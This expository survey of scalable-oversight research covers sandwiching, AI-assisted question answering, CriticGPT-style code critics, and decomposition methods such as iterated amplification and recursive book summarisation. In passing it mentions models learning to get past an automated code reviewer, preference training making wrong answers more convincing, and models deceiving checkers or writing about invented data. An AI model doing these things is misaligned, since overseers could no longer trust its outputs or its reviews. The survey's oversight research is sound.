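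To test whether sandwiching was workable at all, Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest help they could think of, a conversation with a 52-billion-parameter language model that often made mistakes. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten participants. Five answered questions from MMLU, a large collection of school to professional level exam questions, and the other five answered QuALITY questions, with five minutes for each question. All the questions had four options.

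Participants answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything. A reset button cleared its memory of the conversation, so they could repeat a question and see whether the answer changed. After each question, they saw the correct answer.

| | MMLU | QuALITY (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
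| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs clearly beat both the people and the model working alone. Bowman and colleagues got the model's best solo results by having it write out its reasoning twenty times, keeping the version that a reward model scored highest, and then asking for an answer. If they had only asked the model directly, the pairs' lead over it would have looked almost twice as large.

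The participants' notes suggest that they did some real checking of the assistant's answers. On MMLU, many asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the question itself, so that a wrong answer from the assistant wouldn't influence them. Some asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, with a reset in between. They learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer and then searched the story for the quote.

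These numbers warrant caution. They come from eight people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group who had scored too high without the assistant (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). These two were not the non-experts the experiment required, and were apparently very good at trivia and speed-reading. Excluding them is defensible, but it also removes the people the assistant was least likely to help.

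Showing participants the correct answers is a bigger departure from the design. It told them which of their methods worked, and real annotators never find that out. The participants seem to have learned little from the answers, since their accuracy rose by less than a percentage point on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But seeing the answers did save them from having to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to trust.

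Participants' confidence would have been a poor substitute for the hidden answers. With the assistant, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On MMLU questions where the pooled vote had the maximum confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the claims sounded plausible and participants had no way to check them.

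### "Answer if I know, otherwise defer"

The table gives one accuracy per condition, so it doesn't show how people did where the model was wrong, or how they outperformed it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the conversations to find out. On MMLU, participants sent more messages on average when they ended up wrong (5.6) than when they ended up right (4.5), and the gap was wider in a second set of data from the same researchers (5.8 against 3.6). One might expect the opposite if cross-examination was what helped.

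Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from a much simpler strategy, which is to answer the question yourself if you know the answer and go with the model otherwise. Take someone who is certain of 20% of the items, and right about them, and who defers on the rest to a model that is right on 65% of those. Their score is

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.65 = 0.72$$

This is seven points better than the model's 65%, from a person with no skill at checking its answers.

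The numbers in the table fit this explanation fairly well. People who know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest will score 57%, as the participants did on MMLU. If they instead deferred to the model on the rest, and it was right 57% of the time on those items too, they would score about 76%, close to the actual 75%. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, which is about five points too low. This rough calculation probably overstates the benefit of deferring, because questions that stump a person are likely to be harder than average for the model as well.

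The evidence from conversation length is also weaker than it looks, because people presumably talk longer about hard questions, which they get wrong more often anyway. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its result. Asking for a quote and looking it up is a kind of checking, and it may well explain the gain on that dataset.

The distinction matters because the gains from deferring shrink as models become more accurate. If the model in the example scored 95% instead of 65%, the pair would score 96%, one point more than the model alone. People would then add almost nothing unless they could tell when the model was wrong about something they didn't know.

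### Two tests on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues next ran a study with questions that people could seldom answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar, and each had two options. The 192 participants, recruited online, each answered four questions, first alone and then after chatting with an assistant. The assistant was GPT-3.5 according to the methods section, although the introduction to the study mentions GPT-4. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. In the instructions, participants read that the assistant was usually but not always right, along with the tricks from the 2022 experiment, including the resets.

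Before the chat, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option. These were meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after the chat, so the assistant helped them a great deal compared with working alone. They still did worse than if they had accepted the model's direct answers, which would have scored 75%.

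In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. Every participant had one question that the model answered wrong, so $w$ was 72 out of 192, or 37.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, so $r$ must have been about 82%. Participants gained about nine points by overruling the model when it was wrong and lost about thirteen by overruling it when it was right, for a net loss of four points.

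The 37.5% figure slightly overstates how well participants did. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the assistant switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. Another 11 came down to slips, luck or prior knowledge, and in one more the participant broke the rules by looking elsewhere. In the remaining 40, participants noticed a contradiction in what the model told them or worked out the answer from several of its statements. They therefore reached the right answer through checking on about a fifth of the questions where it was needed. Recchia and colleagues doubt that such checking would work on a model whose mistakes were consistent with each other, or on one that was good at lying.

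The two arguments had no clear effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. They made people more accurate where the model was wrong, with no detectable loss of accuracy where it was right. This is the most encouraging finding in the study, but it was exploratory and needs repeating. People who had read both sides moved less far towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This made their stated probabilities slightly worse, because being confident in the model, which was right three times out of four, improved scores in this test.

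The 2022 gains may have come partly from practice, not only from what people already knew. Those participants worked through a hundred questions and saw the answer every time, while the later ones had four questions, spent about seven minutes on each, and got no feedback.

To give people a better chance in their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well enough in a small trial, and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The first item on the list was to find the exact meaning of the two verbs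 that distinguished the options.

The list didn't improve accuracy. Participants got 73% right with it and 74% without it, and after 20 minutes of research neither group did better than someone who always agreed with GPT-4. This may be partly because the lists were poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert anywhere useful. The results look worse when split by whether GPT-4 was right. People with the list were more hesitant than people without it to move towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but moved towards it just as much when it was wrong.

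More worrying, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the study, which offered participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. People may have grown more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any claim in the reasoning, even an irrelevant one. In the funeral example, someone could verify that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I", which is true but appears in both translations.

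Ten more people answered the questions with web search but no AI system, and they also got 73% right. There is therefore no clear sign that seeing GPT-4's answer helped or hurt accuracy on average, though ten people are too few to rule out harm. The lack of a visible benefit is odd, because a second opinion that is right 75% of the time should help. If the searchers' mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, the two would agree on about 62% of the questions and be right on 89% of those. An annotator who reads GPT-4's answer before researching the question no longer gives an independent opinion, so the information from their agreement is lost.

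Scores also varied widely among the ten. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Recchia and colleagues tried to reproduce the skill of the best two by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 72 records of how they had searched. The fine-tuned model did no better than GPT-4o did when asked directly.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges with a modern frontier model did better using an oversight method than by simply reading the model's honest attempt at an answer. They therefore want future tests to include annotators who have already seen the model's answer. Withholding that answer until annotators have made up their own minds may not be enough, because people who expect a capable model to be right can often guess its answer.

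## Pointing out errors with AI-written critiques

In the chat experiments, annotators had to decide what to ask and which of the model's claims to check. A critic, a model that writes critiques, reduces this work by reading the question and answer, quoting a passage from the answer and stating what is wrong with it. The annotator then has to check one claim about a few lines instead of searching the whole program.

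In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), ChatGPT was asked to write a program that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path began with those characters. An AI critic quoted that check and objected that a folder with a similar name would pass it too. An annotator who had missed this error could confirm it in a minute by thinking of a folder called "/safedir-old". The critique also overstated some lesser issues, such as the program opening files only for reading.

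A critic can therefore be useful even if some of its claims are false, as long as annotators can reject the false ones quickly. Whether they can is the main thing to look for in the experiments below.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

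The models learned over several rounds by imitating people. Annotators wrote summaries, and a model learned to write similar ones. Annotators then marked whether that model's summaries had flaws and wrote critiques of the flawed ones. A new model learned from all of this and wrote critiques, and annotators marked which were valid and helpful. The final model could write a critique and estimate whether a summary had any flaw and whether a critique was helpful.

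To test the critic, Saunders and colleagues asked annotators to write every criticism of a summary they could think of. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful they were, and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted annotators found about 50% more criticisms. On the model's own summaries, annotators found something to criticise 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with help.

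Those extra criticisms might have been false ones that annotators accepted. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had some annotators write misleading summaries with a hidden flaw, then asked these writers whether other annotators had found it. Annotators found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with AI help. The writers also judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The share of invalid criticisms hardly changed, but as the total rose, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

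This is good evidence that critiques helped, but it comes from 2022 models and a task that people could already do in about ten minutes. Assisted annotators still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Most of the extra criticisms were about minor points, usually something the summary had left out, and some were nit-picking. The model's critiques were also helpful less often than human-written ones.

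### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious each valid criticism was, and they kept the answer with the milder one. If the model's ratings lead to better choices than its critiques do, the ratings must contain information that the critiques leave out.

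On summaries, the ratings led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap was about as large for big models as for small ones. The same was true of a logic puzzle. On six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques led to better choices. The gap depends on the task, and there is no clear sign that it goes away as models grow.

The gap matters because annotators don't hear about flaws that the model can detect but not state. But it doesn't prove that the model is leaving a specific objection out of its critique. The ratings may partly reflect clues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style associated with weak summaries in the training data. The *FindTheFlaws* results show a similar gap between detecting a flaw and stating it.

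McAleese and colleagues found the reverse on computer code. They trained a classifier to detect whether someone had inserted a bug in a program, then looked at the 10% of programs on which it was most confidently wrong. Their critics still caught the bug in about 54% of these, so a low rating is a poor guide to what a critic could have pointed out. They left the question of the gap to future work.

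### Training a critic on inserted bugs

A model that only imitates people is unlikely to write a critique that no annotator would have written. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, therefore used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to review code.

RLHF requires people to say which of several critiques is best. An annotator who can't find the bug in a program can't tell whether a critique missed it, and may not be able to check an obscure claim about it either. McAleese and colleagues got around this by having annotators put the bugs in themselves:

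1. *Insert a bug.* An annotator edits a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT wrote, then describes it as if they had caught it in a code review. They also check that an existing critic misses it at least once in three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this.
2. *Rank critiques.* The same annotator compares four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on their own description. They rate whether each critique mentions the bug, misses other serious problems, makes trivial complaints or invents problems, and how good it is overall.
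3. *Fit a reward model.* The reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. *Train the critic.* The critic learns to write critiques that score well on the reward model.
5. *Search.* When someone uses the critic, a search procedure generates many critiques of the program and picks one.

In one example of an inserted bug, a function that was supposed to return several separate empty lists instead returned the same list several times, so changing one would change them all. Anyone who has read the annotator's description of the bug can easily see whether a critique mentions it.

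The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each of them to quote another passage. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it chooses the critique $c$ that maximizes

$$R(c) + \lambda\, h(c)$$

where $R(c)$ is the reward model's score, $h(c)$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes four. The longer one wins if $\lambda$ is more than 0.3. A developer can therefore make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it. In most of the experiments, CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

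The inserted bugs serve as reference answers. Annotators agreed with each other much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. In an automated version of the evaluation, critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse. But the reference covers only the bug the annotator inserted, so it can't be used to check the critic's other claims about the program.

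Inserted bugs also differ from the errors that models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than natural errors in ChatGPT's code. However, an annotator had already spotted every natural error in their comparison. Neither set represents the natural errors that people miss, which are the ones a critic is most needed for. This mismatch seems to matter, because without the search CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

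### How much CriticGPT helped

Annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on natural errors and in over 80% on inserted bugs. The people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' self-reported Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues think they did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries or because the bugs were hard to find.

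These results come from a 2024 model, and stronger models might do better. Annotators' preference for CriticGPT's critiques is weaker evidence than a count of bugs, because training rewarded CriticGPT for writing critiques that annotators from the same pool would rate highly. But CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did, as measured against a reference answer.

Other annotators started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. These teams were more thorough than people working alone, and they invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT, probably because annotators often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. Deleting a false comment makes a critique more accurate but doesn't find another bug. Annotators preferred the teams' critiques to those of people alone in 60% of comparisons, about the same as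 the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated as flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This suggests that CriticGPT found real errors, but the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Without reference answers, it is also unknown how often a false critique persuaded the second annotator.

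In all of these experiments, McAleese and colleagues assume that an annotator who knows about more bugs will give better labels. They checked this assumption directly on competition programming problems, where automatic tests show which solutions work. Annotators saw one working and one failing solution, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy.

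This is the closest experiment to the case of the two database programs, so the negative result is disappointing. It may not apply to current critics, because McAleese and colleagues used an early critic without the search. They also gave the critic only one attempt at finding the fault, though they had sampled ChatGPT many times per problem to get any working solution. The experiment does show that a critic can be good at finding inserted bugs and still not help people choose between two answers to a hard problem.

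### The cost of invented bugs

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, along with some false or trivial complaint. Suppose annotators have to check 100 programs, 20 of which have a serious bug. The developer can set the critic to write short or long critiques:

| | Serious bugs found | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short critiques | 12 | 30 |
| Long critiques | 16 | 120 |

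The long critiques point out four more bugs and contain 90 more false claims. If an annotator needs three minutes to dismiss a false claim, dismissing the extra ones takes four and a half hours, or a little over an hour for each extra bug. That may be worth the time, since an annotator might easily spend 50 minutes on a single program without finding anything.

The calculation changes if annotators sometimes believe the false claims. Suppose each of the 90 false claims is about a different correct program. If annotators accept one in ten, they wrongly mark down nine programs while catching four bugs. The long critiques reduce the total number of errors only if annotators accept fewer than four of the 90. The best setting therefore depends on both the critic and how well people reject false claims. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting would be best for training a model, because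 comparing several would have required a separate round of data collection for each.

The problem is probably worse in practice than in their tests, because every program in both test sets had a known bug. Many real programs have no serious bug, and for those programs a search that forces the critic to quote a passage will produce only false or trivial complaints.

Trivial complaints can be harder to deal with than false ones because they are true. *FindTheFlaws* and the inserted bugs test whether a critic can find an error that an expert has marked, but not whether it can tell a serious problem from a small one. Work on AI reviews of scientific papers suggests that models are weak at this. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) finds that human reviewers give the main text and the appendix different weight, whereas language models treat a paper as a single unit. The study doesn't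 check whether the models' complaints were correct. In *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), telling models to write like experts could make their reviews seem more systematic and authoritative without necessarily improving their judgement, which would mislead an annotator who goes by tone.

### Later critics

A critic trained only by imitation may rarely flag errors. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise its own reasoning as it went along. After imitation training, the model accepted 98.8% of right answers but caught only 11.4% of wrong ones. It flagged 4% of its answers, although 27% were wrong. Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate critiques raised the flagged share to 21%, when 29% were wrong.

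A developer can also change how readily a critic objects by changing the reward. One scheme in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) gives the critic 0.8 for correctly calling an answer wrong and 0.6 for correctly passing one. If the critic puts a probability $p$ on the answer being wrong, objecting earns $0.8p$ on average and passing earns $0.6(1-p)$. Objecting pays when

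$$0.8p > 0.6(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

With equal rewards, the threshold would be 0.5. As expected, the critic trained this way passed fewer of the right answers, but a larger share of the answers it passed were right.

Shifting the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another, but a second check on the critic may reduce invented faults directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to find faults in mathematical proofs and adds a step called meta-verification to check the faults it reports. According to the paper, this largely reduces invented faults.

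Developers can also insert errors without paying people to do it. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), which studies answers that misreport figures from a table, uses simple rules to insert four types of error into answers and trains one version of a small critic (four billion parameters) on them. This is cheap, but the rules only produce the kinds of error that somebody thought of.

Other researchers judge a critic by whether its critiques help a model correct its answers. *Critique-RL* (2025) examined 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and reports that 93.3% were of high quality. The sample leaves out every critique that failed or that objected to a right answer, so it provides little evidence of how often an annotator would see false claims in critiques. Critiques can also improve decompositions by pointing out badly chosen parts.

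If a critique is too hard to check, a critic could criticise it in turn. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this helped when people did the judging. It suggests that each further level shifts attention from details to general principles, which people find easier to compare. The results were weaker when AI systems both criticised and judged, apparently because the models tended to add up the earlier verdicts instead of looking for the decisive error.

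OpenAI, whose AI systems write more code than people can thoroughly check, also uses critiques in its everyday work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the company's automated code reviewer. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, reported that the reviewer comments on every change developers propose to OpenAI's own code, and that over 80% of their reactions are positive. The reviewer works much better when it has access to the whole codebase and not just the changed lines. The CriticGPT work could not have shown this because its programs were short.

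According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a software company's summary of OpenAI's work, the reviewer can run code, and OpenAI tuned it to avoid false alarms even if it finds fewer bugs. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, which shows that they found those comments worth acting on, but neither this figure nor the positive reactions measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz mentions two further risks, that developers will rely on the reviewer too much and that models will learn to get past it. The second is especially relevant because the same model writes and reviews the code.

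### When an answer comes with its own explanation

Models often explain their answers even when no one asks for a critique, and an annotator might hope to spot an error in the explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as how well an explanation helps a reader tell whether the answer is right.

They measure it by first asking a rater to judge answers without the explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers that the rater accepted (TP), wrong answers they rejected (TN), wrong answers they accepted (FP) and right answers they rejected (FN). A rater then judges the answers with the explanation, and $v$ is the share of correct judgements in each group:

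$$v_{\mathrm{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\mathrm{TP}} + v_{\mathrm{TN}} + v_{\mathrm{FP}} + v_{\mathrm{FN}}\right)$$

Someone who accepts every answer has a $v_{\mathrm{bal}}$ of $(1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5$, the same as someone who guesses, no matter how accurate the model is.

In the human part of the study, 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped. The students had passed a maths test to take part and could mostly judge the answers without explanations, so they were unlike annotators who can't. Language models that had to rate answers at once, without reasoning, improved from 55% to 85% accuracy when they saw the explanation. Explanations may therefore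 help weak raters most, although people might not respond to them as language models do.

Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for the rest of the study. They found that explanations from more accurate models were often worse at exposing errors. On the exam questions in MMLU, raters accepted some wrong answers when they saw no explanation. With the explanation, they caught 48% of these errors when the answers came from OLMo 2, a model with seven billion parameters, but only 5% when they came from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Part of the difference may be that DeepSeek-V3's errors were on harder questions. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest $v_{\mathrm{bal}}$ of seven models on competition maths while getting 90% of the problems right.

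Training on human preferences may make the problem worse. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model, through its training. Before preference training, raters caught 72% of the grade-school maths errors they had previously accepted, compared with 60% after it and 66% for the version its developers released. This fits the worry that training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing, but the result comes from a single model and the effect was partly reversed in the released version.

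Rewriting the explanations as numbered steps, or in simpler or more cautious language, did not reliably help, but adding information did. On maths problems, a model compared the answer with several alternatives and rewrote the explanation to show where they disagreed, which raised $v_{\mathrm{bal}}$ by 0.02 to 0.08. That method failed on factual questions, but another worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in the explanation, and the rewritten version included its objections in brackets next to the relevant claims. This raised $v_{\mathrm{bal}}$ by 0.03 to 0.09. The objections are essentially critiques, but they came from a stronger model than the ones that answered the questions. A developer supervising its strongest model will not have a stronger one to use.

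## Breaking a long task into parts a person can check

A critique helps most when the fault is in a few lines the annotator can read. Other outputs are hard to judge because the verdict depends on many considerations at once or on more text than anyone has time to read. Decomposition splits such a task, or its answer, into parts that are each easier to check.

### A tree of subquestions

Suppose an annotator has to say which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. A quick judgement may well be wrong, and it would take about ten years to see how a design works in practice. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, split this question into smaller ones. A shortened version of their tree looks like this:

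- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - How many people would use each one?
    - Which groups of passengers would each one serve badly?
  - Which costs less?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

Christiano and colleagues propose iterated amplification, which pairs a person $H$ with several copies of an AI system $X$. They call this team $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. $H$ chooses a useful subquestion and a copy of $X$ answers it. After a few rounds, $H$ uses the answers to answer the main question. The developer then trains $X$ to give the team's answer directly, and $H$ starts again with the improved $X$.

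At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can only answer the questions they could have answered alone. $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then use $X$'s help to answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ learns in turn, and the process repeats. This works as long as $H$ and several copies of $X$ together do better than a single copy, even if the teamwork is very inefficient. For example, $X$ can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

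Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one of them, $X$ sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after many shuffles. If $\sigma^k(x)$ is the position of item $x$ after $k$ shuffles, then

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\left(\sigma^k(x)\right)$$

To find an item's position after 16 shuffles, $H$ asks where it is after 8, and then asks where an item starting from there would be after 8 more. $X$ learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on reference answers. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of $H$, so the experiments show that this kind of training can work when someone supplies good subquestions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that people can supply them for a transit system.

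Once trained, $X$ also answers in one step, without the tree, so an annotator who later doubts its answer has no parts to check unless the developer has kept some.

Recursive reward modelling instead splits up the job of judging a finished output. For a research paper by an AI system, helper systems might check that the experiments were sound and that the results are new and accurately reported. Leike and colleagues point out that the list of aspects to check has to be complete. If no helper checks whether the data are real, the system may learn to write clear and original papers about invented data. They suggest having one AI system propose the list and another look for omissions.

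Ought (2020), an organisation that studied how groups can do complex work when each member sees very little of it, provides some early evidence on whether people can judge a whole from its parts. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and not the review. The baseline without any steps was no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Results were better for arguments with one or two levels of steps, because participants could spot implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. This only worked for some arguments, and Ought describes its analysis as exploratory.

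### Summarising a book that the annotator has not read

The first large test of decomposition with human feedback was on novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarise books that averaged over 100,000 words. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). Length was also a problem for annotators, who needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. The 2026 paper suggests using the same decomposition approach to check AI summaries of discussions among very large groups.

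A simple program therefore cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, annotators saw only the text that the model was summarising there:

| Level | Text the annotator saw | Tasks per book |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | About 450 words of the book | About 200 |
| Section | 10–13 passage summaries | About 20 |
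| Higher levels | 2–8 summaries from the level below | A few |

Annotators also saw earlier summaries from the same level so they could follow the story. They either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or compared two of the model's summaries for RLHF. Either task usually took 10 to 15 minutes, less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

Wu and colleagues told annotators to judge a summary only against the text in front of them. This kept the tasks short, but annotators at higher levels had to treat the lower-level summaries as true. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. An annotator who sees only the passage could easily approve that summary, and annotators at the next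 level would then have to treat the proposal as part of the plot.

To test the finished model, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write a summary and rate the model's summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and many read like lists of events. Its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir starts with his election as president and leaves out the childhood, marriage and early career that the best human summary describes.

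Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate on the way up the tree. The errors seem to have affected the annotators too, since annotators agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries. This may be one reason training on all levels of the tree worked no better than training on only the first section of each book and that section's passages.

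Some of these errors can be fixed. Anyone with access to the tree can trace a surprising fact back to the passage it came from. Wu and colleagues thought it would help to let annotators consult the book when summaries conflicted, but they didn't do this because their models could read so little text and it would have made the annotators' task harder. Omissions are harder to fix because an annotator can check each summary against its source and find nothing wrong. A clue in a mystery may look unimportant until the last chapter, and a character's growing resentment may consist of details that are each too small for a chapter summary.

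The study shows that annotators can train a model on a task that is too long for them to judge directly. It doesn't show how much accuracy was lost because the annotators hadn't read the books, since Wu and colleagues didn't train a second model on the judgements of people who had read them. They estimate that the same working time would have covered at most 2,000 whole books, compared with about 100,000 of the smaller tasks.

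### Learning which split helps

A program is harder to split than a book, which can be cut every few hundred words, because there are many ways to split a program and some don't help. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, tried to learn which ones do. GPT-4 wrote programs for competition problems. A model then rewrote each program that failed as a set of functions, with a description of each function's subtask, before people repaired it. An automatic check compared the outputs of the two versions on test cases to make sure the rewrite hadn't corrected the program, so that any help came from the new structure.

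They measured how much a split helps by its assistive value:

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \mathrm{eval}\left(A_d^t\right)\, dt$$

Here $A_d$ is the program after the split, $A_d^t$ is the state it is in after someone has worked on it for time $t$, and $\mathrm{eval}$ is the share of tests that it passes. If we plot the share of tests passed against time, the assistive value is the area under the curve up to time $T$. Suppose two people each spend 30 minutes repairing the same program, which one of them receives as split A and the other as split B:

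| | Minutes 0–5 | Minutes 5–20 | Minutes 20–30 | Assistive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 40% | 40% | 100% | $0.4 \times 20 + 1 \times 10 = 18$ |
| Split B | 40% | 90% | 90% | $0.4 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 25 = 24.5$ |

Split B has the higher value because the program improves sooner, although only the person with split A finishes the repair. The measure therefore suits a developer who cares about quick progress. If a program that fails a tenth of its tests is useless to the developer, the number of programs people repair completely also matters, and Wen and colleagues report it.

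To collect examples, they had people repair programs that various models had split in different ways. Afterwards, each person wrote down how the split had helped or hindered them. Wen and colleagues then picked five pairs in which one split had a clearly higher assistive value and the comments explained why. These five pairs went into the prompts for three steps:

1. *Critique.* A model reads a split program and predicts what someone repairing it would complain about.
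2. *Refine.* A model rewrites the split to deal with the complaint.
3. *Rank.* A model compares several rewritten versions and picks the one that should have the highest assistive value.

GPT-4 did all three. It learned from the examples in its prompt, with no further training.

Thirty programmers spent a total of 177 hours on the repair work. Eleven were experts, six of them medallists in national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but seldom hard ones. The test set was 30 problems that GPT-4's own program had failed to solve, and nobody repaired the same problem twice.

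| | Original program | Learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts: programs fully repaired | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts: programs fully repaired | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts: time until programs passed 68% of tests on average | 40 minutes | 12 minutes |

With the learned split, non-experts did about as well as experts without it. The gains are large and statistically significant, but with 30 problems, the non-experts' improvement is only about ten programs. Nearly all the benefit was on hard problems, and splitting made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes without it.

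Some of the successful splits showed what the program had left out. In one program, the split put two special cases into their own functions, and people quickly noticed that there should have been a third. In another, about opening and closing doors, the split produced a function that handled a single door. This showed that the program treated the doors independently, although in the problem they affected each other.

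Wen and colleagues compared the learned split with a fixed rule that put every loop and if-statement into a separate function. The rule produced the most functions and the simplest ones, but it helped people less than the learned split did.

People were also bad at predicting which splits would help. Wen and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of splits and asked which would make the repair easier. The annotators' majority vote was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-4 with the five example pairs was right 78.1% of the time. After repairing programs, however, people rated the learned splits as the most helpful. A developer choosing between kinds of assistance should therefore measure how people work with each, or at least ask them after they have used it.

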